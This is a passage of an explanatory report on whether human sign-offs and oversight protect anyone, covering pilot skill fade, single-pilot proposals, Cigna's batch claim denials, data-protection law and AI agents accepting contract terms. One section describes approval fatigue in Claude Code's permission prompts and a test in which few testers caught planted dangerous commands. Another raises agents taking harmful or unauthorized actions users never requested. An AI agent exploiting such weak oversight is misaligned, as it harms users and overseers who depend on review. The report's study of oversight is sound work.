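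The crash is weak evidence that automation erodes skill, because the pilots had never been taught the skill they lacked. It also complicates the case for a second pilot, since two were present and AVweb lists a breakdown in their cooperation among the reasons they failed to recover. Still, a lone copilot with the same training would have faced the same alarms without a colleague who might have thought of the right procedure.

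### Which flying skills fade

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied skill loss more directly in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, in three phases of flight and at three levels of automation. At the highest level, the automatic systems flew the aircraft. At the middle level, the pilots steered by hand. At the lowest, they also worked from raw instrument readings, without the flight director, a display that shows a pilot how to steer. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers recorded how often a pilot strayed significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course.

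The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. Werfelman (2015) reported in *Use It or Lose It* that they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. With the automation off, a pilot has to remember where the aircraft is, where it is going and where it should be going, and keep updating that picture. Casner told Inside Science that this is "flat-out intellectual work" and that the more worrying problems appeared there.

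The sample of sixteen pilots is small. If each performs a task once, one more mistake raises the group's error rate by about six percentage points. Casner and colleagues also suggest that pilots may keep their thinking skills better if they actively supervise the automation. That is plausible, but pilots who pay close attention during cruise may also study more at home, so attention alone may not explain the difference.

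The usual remedy for fading skills is to fly by hand more often, but a pilot who switches off the autopilot on a clear day and follows the map display mostly practices skills that last anyway. To keep the skills that do fade, she also has to switch off the guidance and work out her own position, or deal with conflicting instrument readings. Much of this is better practiced in a simulator, where her mistakes endanger nobody and an instructor can make any instrument fail.

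### A control that works and a pilot who can't use it

A control can become vestigial without any change to the hardware. If the pilots can no longer fly without the autopilot, the control stick does little to protect passengers. An inspector who moves the stick and sees the right surfaces on the wings and tail respond will still conclude that it works.

Better automation can speed this up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autopilot disconnects unexpectedly 100 times in a million flight hours, and that pilots mishandle one handover in 1,000 badly enough to crash. That makes 0.1 crashes per million hours. A new autopilot disconnects only 20 times in the same period, but its pilots get so little practice that they crash after one handover in 100. Crashes double to 0.2 per million hours. If training kept the pilots at their old standard, the new autopilot would cut crashes to 0.02.

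A regulator who checks only the hardware cannot detect this loss of skill, and so must also test the people under the conditions in which they would need the controls. If the examiner announces each failure beforehand, the test would miss much of the difficulty, since a real handover comes as a surprise, perhaps after uneventful hours. People who supervise AI decisions face a similar problem.

### One pilot awake, one asleep

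Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, which they call "extended minimum-crew operations" (eMCO). A later step would be to fly whole trips with a single pilot. In the version that Rutten and colleagues' project tested, the resting pilot is away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up fully and hear a briefing. The lone pilot would have more automation and perhaps help from the ground.

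The project asked whether this would be as safe as two pilots flying together, which amounts to applying the removal test to a person. The table shows what the second pilot does and how well the proposed substitutes would do it.

| The second pilot's job | Proposed substitute | What Rutten and colleagues concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Check the other pilot's decisions | Self-checks, and software for predictable tasks | Nobody has yet found an adequate replacement |
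| Notice that the other pilot is ill | Cameras, eye trackers, heart-rate sensors, visits by cabin crew | Slower and less accurate than a colleague, especially for subtle problems |
| Help in an emergency | Wake the resting pilot | Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes |
| Take over during a toilet break | Wait for the resting pilot to recover | The lone pilot may be unable to wait |

Software that looks for illogical inputs could help detect an ill pilot, but in cruise a pilot may have no reason to touch anything for a long time. During that time, the software could not distinguish an unconscious pilot from a healthy one. Cabin crew could check on the pilot regularly, but the pilot might fall ill just after a visit. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between them on average, and the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in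 for most of the 150 minutes.

In the project's simulator experiments, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had been resting, and the researchers found no effect of grogginess on performance. But pilots reported difficulty working as a team again after an interrupted rest, and those flying alone felt bored throughout. During a medical emergency in the cabin, one pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the error only after the other pilot came back. The experiments had few participants, so they could easily have missed a rare but serious failure.

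Most participants in one experiment also found it hard to follow the rule that a newly woken pilot must wait to become alert before helping. Several called a fixed waiting time unrealistic, especially for a captain. A procedure that people will predictably break in an emergency offers little protection, and following it could be worse than breaking it. Air France 447 hit the water less than five minutes after the emergency began, so a pilot who waited even ten minutes would have been too late to help.

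One argument for the proposal is that pilots would get more chances to sleep, though Rutten and colleagues could not tell whether they would end up less tired. Manufacturers had also withheld details of some planned systems from the researchers. The study therefore concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equal level of safety. This is a weaker claim than saying the idea is dangerous, but it has the same practical effect if the regulator, like EASA, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the pilot.

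Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reported that EASA postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 in January 2025. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the rulemaking task as "on hold" as of October 31, 2025, under a new title about "smart cockpits".

EASA now wants new cockpit technology to be shown to work on flights with two pilots before anyone uses it to justify flying with one. This lets the agency gather evidence while keeping the second pilot as a safeguard. But the second pilot can hide the technology's failures. If she notices after 90 seconds that her colleague is ill and takes over, nobody learns whether the sensor monitoring him would have raised the alarm after two minutes or not at all, unless the airline leaves it running and records its output.

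Pilots' unions are still campaigning to keep at least two pilots on the flight deck of every passenger aircraft, and the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined them in December 2026. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, the head of a flight attendants' union calls the manufacturers' plan cost-cutting. The unions have jobs to protect, but their main argument, that two pilots check each other's work and can take over from each other, matches the study's findings. The savings may be smaller than either side assumes. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit from eMCO unless regulators also let crews work longer shifts, and they saw no sign of such a change.

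### A 40-year exemption for business jets

For 40 years, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exemption let one pilot fly Cessna Citation 500-series business jets that would otherwise have needed two. These jets were certified under Part 25, the design standards that also apply to airliners. The FAA ended the exemption in September 2026, which affected roughly 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption For Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026).

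*FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the rules for single-pilot flights. Such an exemption lets a pilot fly without the required second pilot under certain conditions. If the pilot ignores those conditions, passengers lose the protection of both the second pilot and the conditions.

Business jets are harder to monitor than a robotaxi fleet because they have many owners. Zoox's exemption requires one company to report to NHTSA every month, so the agency can notice fairly soon if the company breaks a condition. A regulator that grants permission to hundreds of separate operators needs another way to check on them, such as unannounced inspections. Without one, it may take a lack of complaints as a sign of compliance.

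### Papers for an aircraft with no cockpit

The pilot of an unmanned aircraft sits at a control station on the ground or supervises software that does the flying. A rule written for crewed aircraft might require a flight manual, a registration certificate and a certificate of airworthiness on board. The manual lets the pilot look up the aircraft's limits and what to do in an emergency. The certificates let an inspector confirm that the aircraft has an owner on record and is fit to fly.

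An operator could satisfy the wording of the "on board" requirement by taping the manual and two certificates inside a small drone, but nobody could read them during the flight, and the extra weight would drain the battery sooner. The manual had to be on board so that the pilot could reach it. If the regulator lets the operator keep the documents at the control station instead, the pilot can consult the manual when something goes wrong, and an inspector can ask to see the certificates.

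If the papers are no longer kept on the aircraft, a farmer who finds a crashed drone in her field can't check them to learn whom to call. The authorities could identify the owner from a registration number on the outside, which weighs almost nothing and is more likely than paper to survive a fire.

Keeping the manual at the control station helps only while someone there can act on it. If one person supervises 50 drones that fly themselves, she may have no time to look up the right page for the one in trouble. The software then needs the limits and emergency procedures built in, and a regulator would have to test whether the drone follows them. The manual would still be useful to mechanics.

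### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

Part 107, the main US rule for small commercial drones, dates from 2016. It requires the pilot or a network of observers to keep the drone in view throughout the flight unless the FAA grants an individual waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. Someone who can see the drone can also see a helicopter approaching it and move the drone out of the way.

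An observer can protect people even when software flies the drone, if he can quickly order it to descend or can alert someone who can. An observer who can do neither is a safeguard in name only, because he cannot prevent a collision. Observers also become impractical over long distances. If each can follow a drone for one mile, inspecting 30 miles of power line after a storm takes 30 people.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Drones would stay at or below 400 feet and take off from sites with controlled access and FAA-approved boundaries, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The height limit should keep them away from most airplanes for most of the flight, but helicopters and crop dusters also fly close to the ground.

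To prevent collisions there, the proposal relies partly on electronic signals. Some crewed aircraft carry ADS-B Out, equipment that broadcasts their position, and a drone's software can use the broadcast to avoid them. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that a crewed aircraft without this or another approved signal would, in some circumstances, have to give way to the drone. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, and flights over the most densely populated areas.

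A pilot can give way only to something she sees. At 100 knots, an airplane covers about 50 meters a second. Assuming a small drone becomes visible at 300 meters, she has about six seconds to spot it, decide which way to turn and get clear, or less if she is looking at her instruments. A duty to yield may settle who is to blame for a collision, but it will probably prevent few collisions unless the drone can also detect aircraft that send no signal. The duty may still help by giving owners a reason to install the equipment.

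The FAA seems to have had doubts about the right-of-way and signaling provisions, since it reopened public comments on them in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's planning for how crewed and unmanned aircraft would communicate with each other and avoid collisions.

The FAA sent the final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on July 10, 2026, without making the text public, according to Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*. The right-of-way provisions may therefore have changed. Congress's deadline is December 7, and the review was still under way on December 3. Until the new rule takes effect, an operator whose drone can inspect 30 miles of power line by itself still needs a waiver or a long row of observers.

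## Does a required human sign-off protect anyone if the person only clicks?

A sign-off by someone who only clicks prevents few mistakes, because the outcome is nearly always the same without it. The signature still records who signed off on a decision, but that person may have had little say in it. European data protection regulators and at least one US judge have refused to count a click alone as human judgment.

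### Sixty thousand denials in a month

In the fall of 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill. Its letter said the test was not "medically necessary" and carried a company doctor's signature. ProPublica, which investigated the case with The Capitol Forum, reported that this doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in one month of 2022.

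Insurance laws and regulations in many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. Regulators told reporters that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and use her expertise. Cigna handles some claims for tests through a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of conditions for which Cigna considers the test necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

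At that speed, reviewing 300,000 cases takes 100 hours in total. At five minutes per case, it would take 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. In a fact sheet, Cigna says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, which covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. According to Cigna, the review takes place after treatment, so nobody has to go without care, and a patient's doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. The company also says that its medical directors review the mismatches and that the software uses no algorithms or artificial intelligence.

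Most of Cigna's reply is compatible with ProPublica's figures. If Cigna paid 94% of PxDx claims in those two months, the 300,000 denials would be the other 6% of about 5 million claims. The reply suggests that the harm to each patient is usually small, but it doesn't explain how a doctor can judge medical necessity in 1.2 seconds. Whether the software counts as AI matters little here, since a simple list can also be wrong about a patient.

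If the former employees are right, the doctor's click fails the removal test, because Cigna would have sent out almost exactly the same denials without the click. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial of van Terheyden's claim. He got his money only after an independent doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, seven months after he had taken it. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, or about 15,000 of the 300,000.

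The clicking did have the useful side effect of creating witnesses. Former Cigna doctors could describe the process to reporters because they had taken part in it, and the company's monthly scorecards listed how many cases each doctor had handled. If software had issued the denials alone, fewer people would have known how it worked.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that it identifies claims the company has a right to deny. He said reviewing each one by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors. That may be a good reason to change the rule requiring a doctor's review so that software can openly decide simple claims, but it doesn't show that Cigna followed the rule.

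### When a person only seems to decide

Whether a person appears to make a decision and whether a person actually influences it are separate questions, as Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) argue in *Strange Loops*. They count a human as involved only if someone has meaningful discretion over particular cases. Combining the two questions gives four possibilities:

| | Someone can influence the case | Nobody can influence the case |
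|---|---|---|
| **A person seems to decide** | Manifest humanity: a judge hears a case | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk must follow a script |
| **The process seems automatic** | Faux automation: a remote worker steers a "self-driving" delivery robot | Full automation: a machine draws lottery numbers |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an earlier version of an object, such as the shutter sound on a phone camera that has no shutter. An office worker whose role is only nominal can be a skeuomorph too. A motor vehicle department clerk who tells a driver that no exceptions are possible looks like someone the driver could persuade, but has no authority to make one.

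The appearance of human review can mislead the person affected. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call it a bait-and-switch, because it suggests a chance of appeal that doesn't exist. It could also discourage real appeals. A patient who sees a doctor's signature on a denial may assume that an expert has studied her file, and pay the bill instead of appealing.

Faux automation, in which people do work that users attribute to software, misdirects complaints. If users of a social network believe that software deleted their posts when a human reviewer did, they will demand better software, when the company may need better-trained reviewers or even more automation. People may also tell a supposed machine things they would keep from a stranger. Customers of Expensify, an app that reads receipts, were dismayed to learn that human workers had been transcribing some of their receipts.

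Both kinds of mismatch also make it hard for the public to decide how much automation it wants. A legislature that requires a doctor's review may think it has ruled out automatic medical denials. If doctors only click, patients still get automatic denials, and legislators have no reason to debate whether to allow them. Cigna had used PxDx for more than a decade before ProPublica described it.

A person can be worth keeping in an automated process even if she doesn't influence the result. Many patients would want a human being to tell them that they are dying, even if software made the prognosis. The doctor who tells them deceives nobody as long as she doesn't claim to have made the prognosis herself.

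### How often people catch a dangerous command

The Cigna figures show how fast people clicked, but not how many errors they missed. Claude Code, a software agent for programmers made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Over time, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

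A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people aren't reading. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. To measure attention, someone has to plant an error and see who notices.

Anthropic tested whether human approval stops dangerous commands, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a program that checks each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

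The testers would have added little to the classifier. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than a programmer whose own database is at risk. Data from real use is consistent with the test result. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. But users mostly chose which method to use, so some of the difference may come from the users or their work.

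Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Permission requests, by contrast, can interrupt a programmer dozens or hundreds of times a day. This suggests that people think harder about a few important decisions than about many small ones. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

Many users avoid the small decisions. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. In August 2026, the company began making the classifier the default for its individual and team plans, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

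### Blame without control

A person who can't prevent a failure may still take the blame for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect those inside. When a complex automated system fails, its operator bears the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

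One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no instrument that directly showed the water level, and the managers had ignored a recurring problem with the filters. Early news coverage still focused on human error.

Elish also discusses an Uber self-driving test car that struck and killed a pedestrian on March 18, 2018, as she crossed a road in Arizona with her bicycle. Uber had put a safety driver at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The car's software did not identify the woman as a pedestrian. The car was a modified Volvo whose own emergency braking would probably have stopped it in time, but that feature was disabled whenever Uber's software was in control.

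Video showed the safety driver looking down just before the crash, and reports suggested she might have been using her phone. Within days, the local police chief said Uber would likely not be at fault and wouldn't rule out charges against the driver. The driver still faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter when Elish wrote.

The safety driver had working controls and the authority to use them, so she was not strictly a nominal human. If she was looking at her phone, she deserves some of the blame. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, because attention fades during long, uneventful monitoring, as it does among airline pilots. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) cites research that found drivers typically need around 10 seconds to regain basic control from an automated system, and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. At 60 km/h, a car covers about 170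 meters in 10 seconds.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the resulting lawsuits targeted its manufacturer. The technicians could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only when patients reported pain. The public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of being blamed right after a highly publicized accident, before anyone has examined the whole system.

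Misplaced blame also makes the next accident more likely, because a company that can dismiss the person who clicked has less reason to repair the software or give her successor more time. Wagner describes software that analyzes travel records to help border police choose which passengers to search. The officers formally make each decision, but he thinks they are very unlikely to ignore a lead from the system. They are personally liable for mistakes, while no legal framework holds the software's developers liable. He therefore treats heavy liability combined with little control as a warning sign that an organization may be keeping someone mainly to take the blame.

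European aviation rules offer a better model. Under their "just culture" principle, front-line staff aren't punished for actions that fit their training and experience, but they are punished for gross negligence and willful violations. Staff can then report a bad procedure without incriminating themselves.

### What the law expects of the person who signs

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and provides safeguards for the people affected. Because of the word "solely", a company might try to escape the restrictions by having an employee approve whatever the software decides.

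In its 2018 guidance, the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection regulators, said a company can't avoid the rules by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having someone routinely apply the software's decisions without any actual influence on the result. The guidance, as quoted by Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, requires human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the available data.

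Suppose a loan officer at a European bank signs 400 software-generated rejections a day and can't open the applicants' files. Under the guidance, these decisions are still solely automated, so Article 22 applies. If the bank gives her the files, enough time and the power to approve a loan, its decisions may fall outside the article. Applicants would then lose the article's safeguards, though they would have a person who can listen to them. If the bank only pretends to make these changes, applicants may have neither the safeguards nor a person who can help.

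The guidance does not seem to set a minimum review time or number of refusals, so regulators have to judge each case. Wagner would extend the rules for full automation to what he calls "quasi-automation", where a person only rubber-stamps a machine's output. Companies would then get no legal benefit from adding a reviewer who barely has time to look.

A US federal judge considered a similar question in a lawsuit over Cigna's PxDx system. The plaintiffs' health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it met this requirement because its doctors use the system. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. He found that this reading conflicted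 with the plan's plain language.

The judge was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so he had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true and did not find that Cigna's doctors had only pushed a button. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed some of the claims, but at least some plaintiffs could continue to argue that the company had breached its duties under the federal law on employee benefits, as Courthouse News reported. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking that law and said PxDx is not an "algorithm". Morbey and Nicholson (2026), lawyers for the two sides, said in a joint filing that the trial was set for November 30, 2027, and that another class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut.

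The ruling shows that a rule's effect can depend on its verb. A doctor who only clicks satisfies a rule that she must *sign* each denial, but not one that she must *determine* whether the care was necessary. Someone who drafts a rule to get a person's judgment should therefore explicitly require that judgment as well as the signature.

Other laws require human oversight of AI in more general terms. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it called such oversight "strictly necessary" to reduce the risks to safety and fundamental rights. Article 14 of the final act covers human oversight. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) criticizes both this article and Article 22 of the GDPR for taking a simplistic view of human involvement, since someone who can only stop a process has much less influence than someone who helps shape the result.

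Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. He concludes that most research suggests people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies expect. He also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the software or giving it up. Low-level staff then tend to be blamed for any harm.

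Anthropic's experiment supports the first part of this argument, at least for people who approve many routine requests, but it doesn't show that human review never works. Green would allow human review if the agency presents evidence that the review works before it starts using the algorithm.

### When a sign-off works

A sign-off can catch mistakes if the reviewer has enough time and information, is competent to judge the case, and has the power to refuse. A record of refusals lets others check whether she is using that power.

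The time a reviewer needs depends on the task. Border guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveler is legitimate, according to a figure from the EU's border agency that Wagner cites. That may be enough to compare a face with a passport photo, but not to judge whether a computer has wrongly flagged the traveler as a smuggler. A regulator can often spot a shortage of time by dividing a reviewer's working hours by the number of cases she handles.

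The reviewer also needs the facts behind the machine's conclusion, because someone who sees only the software's answer has nothing to compare it with. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that PxDx claims sent for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

A competent reviewer knows both the subject and the mistakes the machine tends to make. An experienced driver may expect another driver to be distracted, but not expect software to misidentify an object in plain view. Cigna's medical directors were qualified doctors, but they could not use their training to help patients whose files they never opened.

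The power to refuse depends on how managers treat people who use it. Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna for nearly 15 years, reviewed requests to approve care in advance, a separate process from PxDx. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, report that she caught errors in patients' files, including wrong names, wrong body parts and wrong diseases. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy. Day corrected the mistake, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. She said her bosses warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. Day's review clearly protected patients, but when a doctor has to meet a speed target, each error she stops to fix puts her further behind.

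The protection a sign-off gives also depends on what the reviewer can do besides refuse. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of route-planning software, which can offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or consult the driver throughout the planning. They call the first "trivial monitoring" because the person can stop the process but can't otherwise change its result. Being able to stop it is enough when the danger is a destructive command, but does little for someone whose loan the software has wrongly rejected, because that person needs a reviewer who can approve it.

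The third arrangement gives people the most influence, and their answers along the way help show how the software reached its result. But Chiodo and colleagues argue that it makes responsibility harder to assign, because the decision comes from many exchanges between the person and the machine. A detailed log could help, though it may not show whose contribution caused a mistake.

The number of refusals alone is a poor measure of how well a reviewer catches errors. Wagner suggests that a reviewer with real authority should disagree with the machine regularly, but the right number of refusals depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose software makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions. One reviewer refuses 100 decisions, all of them errors. Another refuses 100 at random and catches about two errors. Both refuse 1% of decisions, but the first catches about 50 times as many errors. An employer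 that set a quota for refusals could easily end up with the second kind of reviewer.

A useful record therefore also shows which refusals turned out to be right and whether a manager reversed them. Employers can plant a few errors, as Anthropic did, and measure how many each reviewer finds. If reviewers find a smaller share after 50 cases, employers can shorten shifts or send each person fewer cases.

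Meeting all these conditions for every case can take a lot of reviewers' time. But spending five minutes on one in 20 of those 300,000 denials would have taken Cigna's doctors 1,250 hours, or about two months of full-time work for four doctors. They would have missed most individual mistakes, but they could have noticed if the list kept rejecting a test that patients needed. Correcting the list would then have spared other patients the same denial, including those who would never have appealed.

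## What is a checkbox worth when the AI ticks it?

When a software agent ticks a box for its user, the tick can still record an agreement and make it binding, but it no longer makes the user stop and think. She has to do that earlier, when she tells the agent what it may agree to. Boxes that state a fact about a particular person, such as her age or that she has checked a record, are a harder case because the agent may be confirming something untrue.

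### What formalities are for

The American legal scholar Lon Fuller gave a well-known account of such steps in his 1941 article "Consideration and Form". He explained that courts refuse to enforce a promise when the other side gives nothing in return partly because of how people make such promises, rather than what they promise. Witnesses may lie or misremember, and people promise things on impulse. Fuller wrote that a formality such as a seal on the document removes both objections. Open Casebook's *Formalism in Our Law of Contracts* reprints the passage.

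The CALI textbook chapter *Bargain or Gift?* summarizes Fuller's account of the three functions of a formality. It provides evidence of the agreement, discourages rash action, and gives people a recognized way to make a promise legally binding, which Fuller called "channeling". Signing a lease in the landlord's office does all three. The landlord gets a written record, the tenant has a moment to reconsider before she signs, and both know that signing ends the negotiation and makes the lease binding.

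Suppose an AI agent orders a printer cartridge and ticks a box saying "I have read and agree". The shop's log records the time, the account and the version of the terms. Both sides can still treat the tick as the moment the order became binding. But the checkbox no longer makes the user pause before buying, and the user may be asleep when the order is placed.

A ticked box is also weaker evidence than it looks when an agent ticks it. The log no longer suggests that the user saw the screen, so someone also needs a record of what she told the agent, and the shop probably doesn't have one. *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, similarly warns that when companies let agents do their purchasing without updated standards for AI-generated logs, poor documentation could hide misconduct, as it did at Enron.

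The pause can move to the moment when the user instructs the agent. She might tell it to accept ordinary terms on orders under $100, but to ask her before agreeing to a subscription that renews automatically or waiving her right to sue. People already click through most boxes without reading, so she may lose little. Suppose she shops at 50 websites a year and would have read the terms at one of them. An agent that checks all 50 and brings her three doubtful clauses gives her more to think about. This works only if the agent reliably stops when it should and she chose the instructions herself. If it accepts all terms because of a default setting she never noticed, she gets no pause.

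### "I have read and agree"

The checkbox for contract terms gives the shop evidence against a customer who later denies the deal, and it gives the customer a warning that she is taking on obligations.

Ticking "I have read and agree to the terms" states that the user has read the terms and also agrees to them. An AI agent can agree on its user's behalf, but it can't make it true that she has read them. This hardly misleads the shop, which knows that few customers read the terms. The shop is misled, though, if it believes that the user authorized the purchase when she didn't.

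US courts look closely at what was on the screen when a person clicked. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent cases, describes a split decision in which a federal appeals court let a consumer out of an arbitration clause because the link to the terms was too easy to miss. *Hoover v. Cleo AI* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, involved users of a personal finance app called Cleo. Text above the button stated that by clicking "I agree" they confirmed they had read the terms, including "a binding arbitration clause". The court held some users to the clause, but not a person who had used only an earlier screen that lacked parts of this notice.

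These visibility tests assume a human operator who is looking at the screen. An agent that reads a page's underlying code can find a pale gray link as easily as a large blue one, while its user sees neither. A judge could find that the page gave clear notice even though no person looked at it. The Cleo users were people, so the court did not have to decide whether notice to an agent counts as notice to its user.

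The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* discusses an open protocol meant to help agents find and verify the legal terms attached to a transaction. Such a protocol could help software detect the terms, as large type helps people notice them. It would also give both sides better evidence of which terms applied. Someone would still have to tell the user about any clause she would object to.

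### What US law says about electronic agents

For more than 20 years, US law has accepted contracts made by software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Its drafters had in mind systems such as a car maker's computer that orders parts when stock runs low.

Under section 14 of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms (Massachusetts Legislature, *Automated transactions; contracts*). This seems to cover an AI agent that orders from an automated website. But section 14 leaves the contract's terms to ordinary contract law, so a court can accept that a sale took place and still reject a particular clause.

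The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar provision, but it explicitly makes a contract formed through an electronic agent valid only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound" (U.S. Code, 2004). E-SIGN's definition of an electronic signature also requires that a person adopt it "with the intent to sign the record". UETA's drafters thought that this intent comes from programming and using the machine. That makes sense for a computer that reorders one part at a fixed price, but less so when a user tells an agent to "sort out my vacation" and it accepts a liability waiver for a diving trip.

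Whether a buyer can cancel a mistaken order can depend on whether she or her AI agent made the mistake. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* asks whether users must pay for an agent's erroneous purchases, and notes that UETA suggests such transactions can be valid. UETA lets a person cancel an order she mistyped on an automated website if the site gave her no chance to correct it. She must report the error promptly, send back or destroy the goods as the seller reasonably instructs, and not have benefited from them. This right covers only errors that individuals make themselves. A user who types 10 when she wants one cartridge may be able to cancel the order, but if her agent turns one into 10, she has to rely on the general law of mistake or the shop's return policy.

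A shop can avoid such cancellations by showing a confirmation screen before it accepts an order. The screen gives a human customer a useful pause. But an agent can confirm the wrong quantity a fraction of a second after entering it, in which case the screen adds a second click to the shop's records without catching the error.

E-SIGN also contains a step that is useful only if the consumer takes it herself. Before a company can use electronic files to give her information the law requires in writing, she must consent in a way that "reasonably demonstrates" that she can open them. A bank might send her a test document and ask for a code printed inside. If her agent finds the code, the bank learns only that the agent can open the file. If she later stops using the agent, she may miss a notice she needs. Congress excluded some of the most urgent notices from the act's general rule, including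 those about utility shutoffs, foreclosure and the cancellation of health insurance, so a company can't rely on that rule to replace them with electronic files.

### An agent in the user's account

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, lifted a lower court's order barring the AI company Perplexity from letting its browser's assistant shop on Amazon for users. Amazon had sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, but the Ninth Circuit found that Amazon was unlikely to win on that claim. It reasoned that the user, rather than Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, and it called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. The court left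 its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

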